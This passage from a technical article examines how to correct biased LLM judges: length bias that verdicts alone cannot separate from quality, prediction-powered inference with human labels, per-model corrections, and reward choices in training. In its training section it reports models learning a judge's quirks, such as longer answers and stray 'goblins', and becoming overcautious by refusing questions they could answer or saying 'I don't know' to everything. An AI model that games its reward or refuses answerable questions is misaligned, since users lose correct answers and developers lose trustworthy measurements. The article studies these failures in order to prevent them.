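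Across 12 benchmarks, this reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges. The method depends on the judges agreeing more on quality than on anything else. If four of five judges strongly favour markdown and are only modestly good at recognising a good answer, the strongest factor could be markdown. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest checking the choice of factor in such cases against a small set of answers rated by people.

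### Why verdicts alone cannot separate quality from length

The difficulty of telling quality from a shared preference also arises with a single judge. Suppose model A always writes long answers, model B always writes short ones, and the judge prefers A in 60% of comparisons. On the Bradley-Terry scale, A appears to be ahead by 0.41. Many combinations of quality and length bias would produce exactly this result, including these three:

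| Judge's bonus for the long answer | A's real lead in quality | Predicted win rate for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.41 | 60% |
| 0.41 | 0 | 60% |
| 0.61 | −0.20 | 60% |

A may be the better model, an equal or the worse one.

Xu and colleagues proved that more comparisons can't settle the question, as long as each answer has its own unknown quality θ and a fixed length x. Let c be the judge's bonus per unit of length. Take any number δ, add δx to the quality of every answer and subtract δ from the bonus. The predicted verdicts stay the same, because

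(θA + δxA) − (θB + δxB) + (c − δ)(xA − xB) = θA − θB + c(xA − xB).

They confirmed this with real verdicts from four open judges. For each possible value of c, they refitted the quality scores and recorded how well the model fitted the verdicts. In all 48 pools of answers, every value of c fitted equally well. The largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest but contained no more information about c.

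Software that reports a corrected score from such data has to add an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. The correction can work well when this is true. In pools where Xu and colleagues made elaboration independent of quality, five cheap judges identified 50% to 80% of the five best answers without correction and 76% to 100% with it. Most frontier judges found all five without correction.

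When better answers also tend to be longer, the correction removes some of the credit they should get for quality. It reduced the share of top answers found from 52% to 43% on SummEval and from 58% to 52% on Nectar. In simulations, correcting began to do more harm than good once the correlation between quality and length exceeded a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

The length corrections for AlpacaEval and MT-Bench avoid the algebraic problem because they give a quality score to each model rather than each answer, and a model's answers vary in length from one prompt to the next. But they still rely on the assumption that a model's longer answers aren't better for some other reason.

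Xu and colleagues propose two ways to replace the assumption with evidence. One is to include matched pairs like the two Moon answers. Any preference that remains after swapping their order is the length bonus. If the judge prefers the long version in 65% of such pairs, the bonus is 0.62. A's real lead in the example above would then be 0.41 − 0.62 = −0.21, so A is the worse model. With matched pairs, the verdicts did help to estimate c, and larger pools helped more. In the smallest pool, the best-fitting value of c made the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable as the worst value within one unit of it.

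This design suits a leaderboard or release test whose operator can rewrite the answers. The rewriting must not add or remove anything that matters. A bonus measured on rewritten answers also may not apply exactly to the longer answers that models write naturally.

The other proposal is to collect a few trusted labels, from people or a stronger judge, and apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With five labels, this check wrongly allowed the correction in 2 of 6,000 trials. With ten or more labels it never did, but there were so few separate pools that the true rate could be as high as 6%.

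The check is conservative, so it also misses many useful corrections. Even with 40 labels, it turned the correction on in only 59% of trials where length was unrelated to quality. Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's verdicts on a pool, though a developer who reuses the pool pays for the labels only once.

### Labelling a sample of answers

Human labels can correct a judge's average score without anyone knowing which biases it has. The standard method, prediction-powered inference, dates from 2023. The judge scores a large set of answers, and people and the judge both score a smaller random sample. The estimate is

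judge's average on the large set + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample.

The second term measures the judge's bias and removes it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that for yes-or-no verdicts, the estimate is right on average, whatever the sizes of the two sets.

In an invented example, a judge accepts 78% of a model's 10,000 answers. People and the judge both label another 400. The judge accepts 60 of these that people reject and rejects 20 that people accept, so the human acceptance rate minus the judge's is (20 − 60) / 400, or −10 percentage points. Adding this to 78% gives a corrected estimate of 68%.

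Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of the estimate:

variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(judge − human) / n,

where N is the number of answers that only the judge scored and n is the number that people labelled. They also describe a refinement that averages the corrected estimate with the plain human average, using the weights that give the smallest error. If the judge also accepted 78% of the labelled sample, the results are as follows:

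| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 answers | 78% | 0.4 points |
| People alone, 400 answers | 68% | 2.3 points |
| Judge corrected by people | 68% | 2.2 points |
| Corrected estimate, best weights | 68% | 2.0 points |

The judge's estimate alone looks the most precise but is wrong by ten points. Once people have labelled 400 answers, the judge's 10,000 verdicts add little, at best making those labels as informative as about 540 would be.

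Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the graded model's answers, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of randomly sampled labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge scores. For example, if a new model gets 90% of answers right and 10% of the judge's verdicts are wrong, the judge's mistakes are as common as the wrong answers it is supposed to find.

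How much such a judge saves depends on which mistakes it makes. The exact limit on the share of labels saved is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For the model that is right 90% of the time, it works out as follows:

| The judge's ten mistakes per 100 answers | Largest share of labels saved |
|---|---|
| Accepts all ten wrong answers | 0% |
| Accepts five wrong answers and rejects five right ones | 20% |
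| Rejects ten right answers | 44% |

All three judges agree with people 90% of the time, so an agreement rate alone doesn't show how much labelling a judge can save.

Savings on real benchmarks also usually stayed within this limit. With yes-or-no scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, a judge more than doubled the value of the labels only when it was a leading model grading the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 sometimes came close to doubling their value but never did.

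A judge can save more if it makes fewer mistakes than the model it grades. If it makes half as many, for instance, the limit rises from a factor of two to four. A judge can be this much better when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a company grades a cheap model with an expensive one. This is least likely with a new frontier model, since the best available judge may be no better than the model.

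### Comparing two models

Comparing models requires labels for each of them, because a judge may be more accurate on one model's answers than on the other's. In the customer-support example from the previous section, the judge accepted 90% of the old version's correct answers, 87% of the new version's, and 5% of incorrect answers from both. A common correction is

true share correct = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / J,

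where J is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for incorrect ones. For the old version J is 0.85, and the formula recovers the right figure: (58.55% − 5%) / 0.85 = 63%. If the developer reuses 0.85 for the new version, the result is (58.30% − 5%) / 0.85 = 62.7%, so the new version still looks worse. With its own J of 0.82, the new version gets the correct 65%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this reversal in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In mathematics, each judge was about equally accurate on both models' answers. In biology, Gemma 4 31B as judge had a J of 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.18 on Gemma 3's (a J of 0 means the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones). With shared labels, one biology comparison confidently favoured the wrong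 model.

Dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch. In one of Fiedler's simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and the shared correction was further from the truth than the judge's raw scores. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model was much more stable.

Collecting separate labels for each model is affordable for a release gate but expensive for a leaderboard. At 400 labels per model, comparing two versions takes 800 labels, while ranking 50 models takes 20,000.

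*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a way to spend less on human labels when deciding whether to release a new version of a model. A prompt on which the old and new versions do equally well adds nothing to the difference between them, so people label only the prompts on which the versions disagree. If they agree on 90 of 100 prompts, people have at most ten to check. A judge can suggest which disagreements to label first, as long as the developer gives every disagreement some chance of being labeled and decides whether to label each one before seeing its label. A biased judge then wastes part of the budget but can't invalidate the result. The method probably works best for short outputs that a program can compare, because two long replies to a customer will nearly always differ.

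The same correction works for search systems. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to measures that score a whole page of results when people grade single documents, and tests it on a public benchmark and in a live A/B test.

All these methods correct an average and leave individual verdicts unchanged. They suit leaderboards and release gates, but they don't help a best-of-n system pick an answer, and they don't stop a policy from learning the judge's preferences. The corrected average also reflects the human raters' preferences, including any for length.

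### Remedies in training

In training, the most direct remedy is to replace the judge with an answer key where one exists. Yue and Vance compared several sources of reward in their factual-question runs. The table shows the results for PopQA, one of their datasets. True reward is 100 if the model answers every question correctly, and "I don't know" earns 50. The last two columns give the share of former-state capitals that each model could name before training but refused to name afterwards.

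| Source of the reward | True reward, Qwen | True reward, Llama | Capitals refused, Qwen | Capitals refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| The model's own majority vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |
| Small judge, lenient | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Small judge, strict | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |

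Both models improved with the answer key and lost almost none of the capitals. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge than the others, did as well without seeing the answers, so paying for a better judge can be an alternative to writing a key. The small judge, Qwen3.5-9B, either taught the models very little or made them refuse most of these questions, depending on how strict it was.

Someone has to write an answer key, and many tasks can't have one. Training with a key can also be unstable. On another dataset, NQ-open, four of six Qwen runs trained with the key ended up saying "I don't know" to every question. Qwen was right on only about half of the questions, so answering and abstaining earned nearly the same reward, which may be why those runs stopped answering.

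Training a model on its own majority vote requires neither an answer key nor a judge. Before training, the model answers each question 32 times. Training then rewards it for giving its most common answer, or for saying "I don't know" where the 32 answers disagreed. Averaged over both models and three datasets, and excluding runs that collapsed, the true reward from this method was within 0.2 points of that from training with the answer key. On TriviaQA, however, Qwen scored 3.4 points lower with the vote than with the key.

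For 750 training questions, the vote requires 24,000 short answers from the untrained model, 32 for each question. It still led the models to refuse to name about one in ten of the capitals they knew. It also rewards any mistake that the model makes consistently, since the most common answer counts as correct. The vote only works for answers that a program can match, such as names and dates, because 32 essays on one subject don't have a most common answer.

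For open-ended writing, a developer can subtract a length penalty from the judge's score, but the right size is hard to find. Suppose the judge gives long answers an extra 0.05, as in the earlier GRPO example. A penalty of 0.05 cancels the bonus exactly, but a penalty of 0.06 leaves short answers 0.01 ahead. Because GRPO magnifies small gaps, the policy would then learn to write short answers as readily as it would have learned to write long ones without the penalty. A penalty that applies only above a limit, say 500 words, needs less precise tuning. It stops answers from growing indefinitely but leaves the bias in place below the limit.

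The evidence on when to penalise length is indirect. In Yue and Vance's runs, the habit of writing long answers spread to new questions, but it also seems to have helped Llama correct some of its mistakes, so a penalty could do harm as well as good. Length correction did harm on SummEval and Nectar, which also suggests caution.

A developer can also audit the rewards during training by comparing, for each prompt, the scores of answers that contain some feature, such as a closing compliment, with the scores of answers that don't. This requires no human labels, because a training run already produces many scored answers to each prompt. OpenAI used a comparison of this kind to trace the goblins to the Nerdy reward.

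Answers with the feature may score higher because they are better in other ways, not because the judge rewards the feature itself. To find out, the developer can delete the feature, such as a compliment, from a few hundred answers, change nothing else and have the judge score them again. If the scores fall, the judge was rewarding the compliment. At the price Soumik reports for Gemini Flash, a thousand such checks would cost about a dollar. Deciding which features to test is harder, because OpenAI could look for "goblin" only after people had noticed the word.
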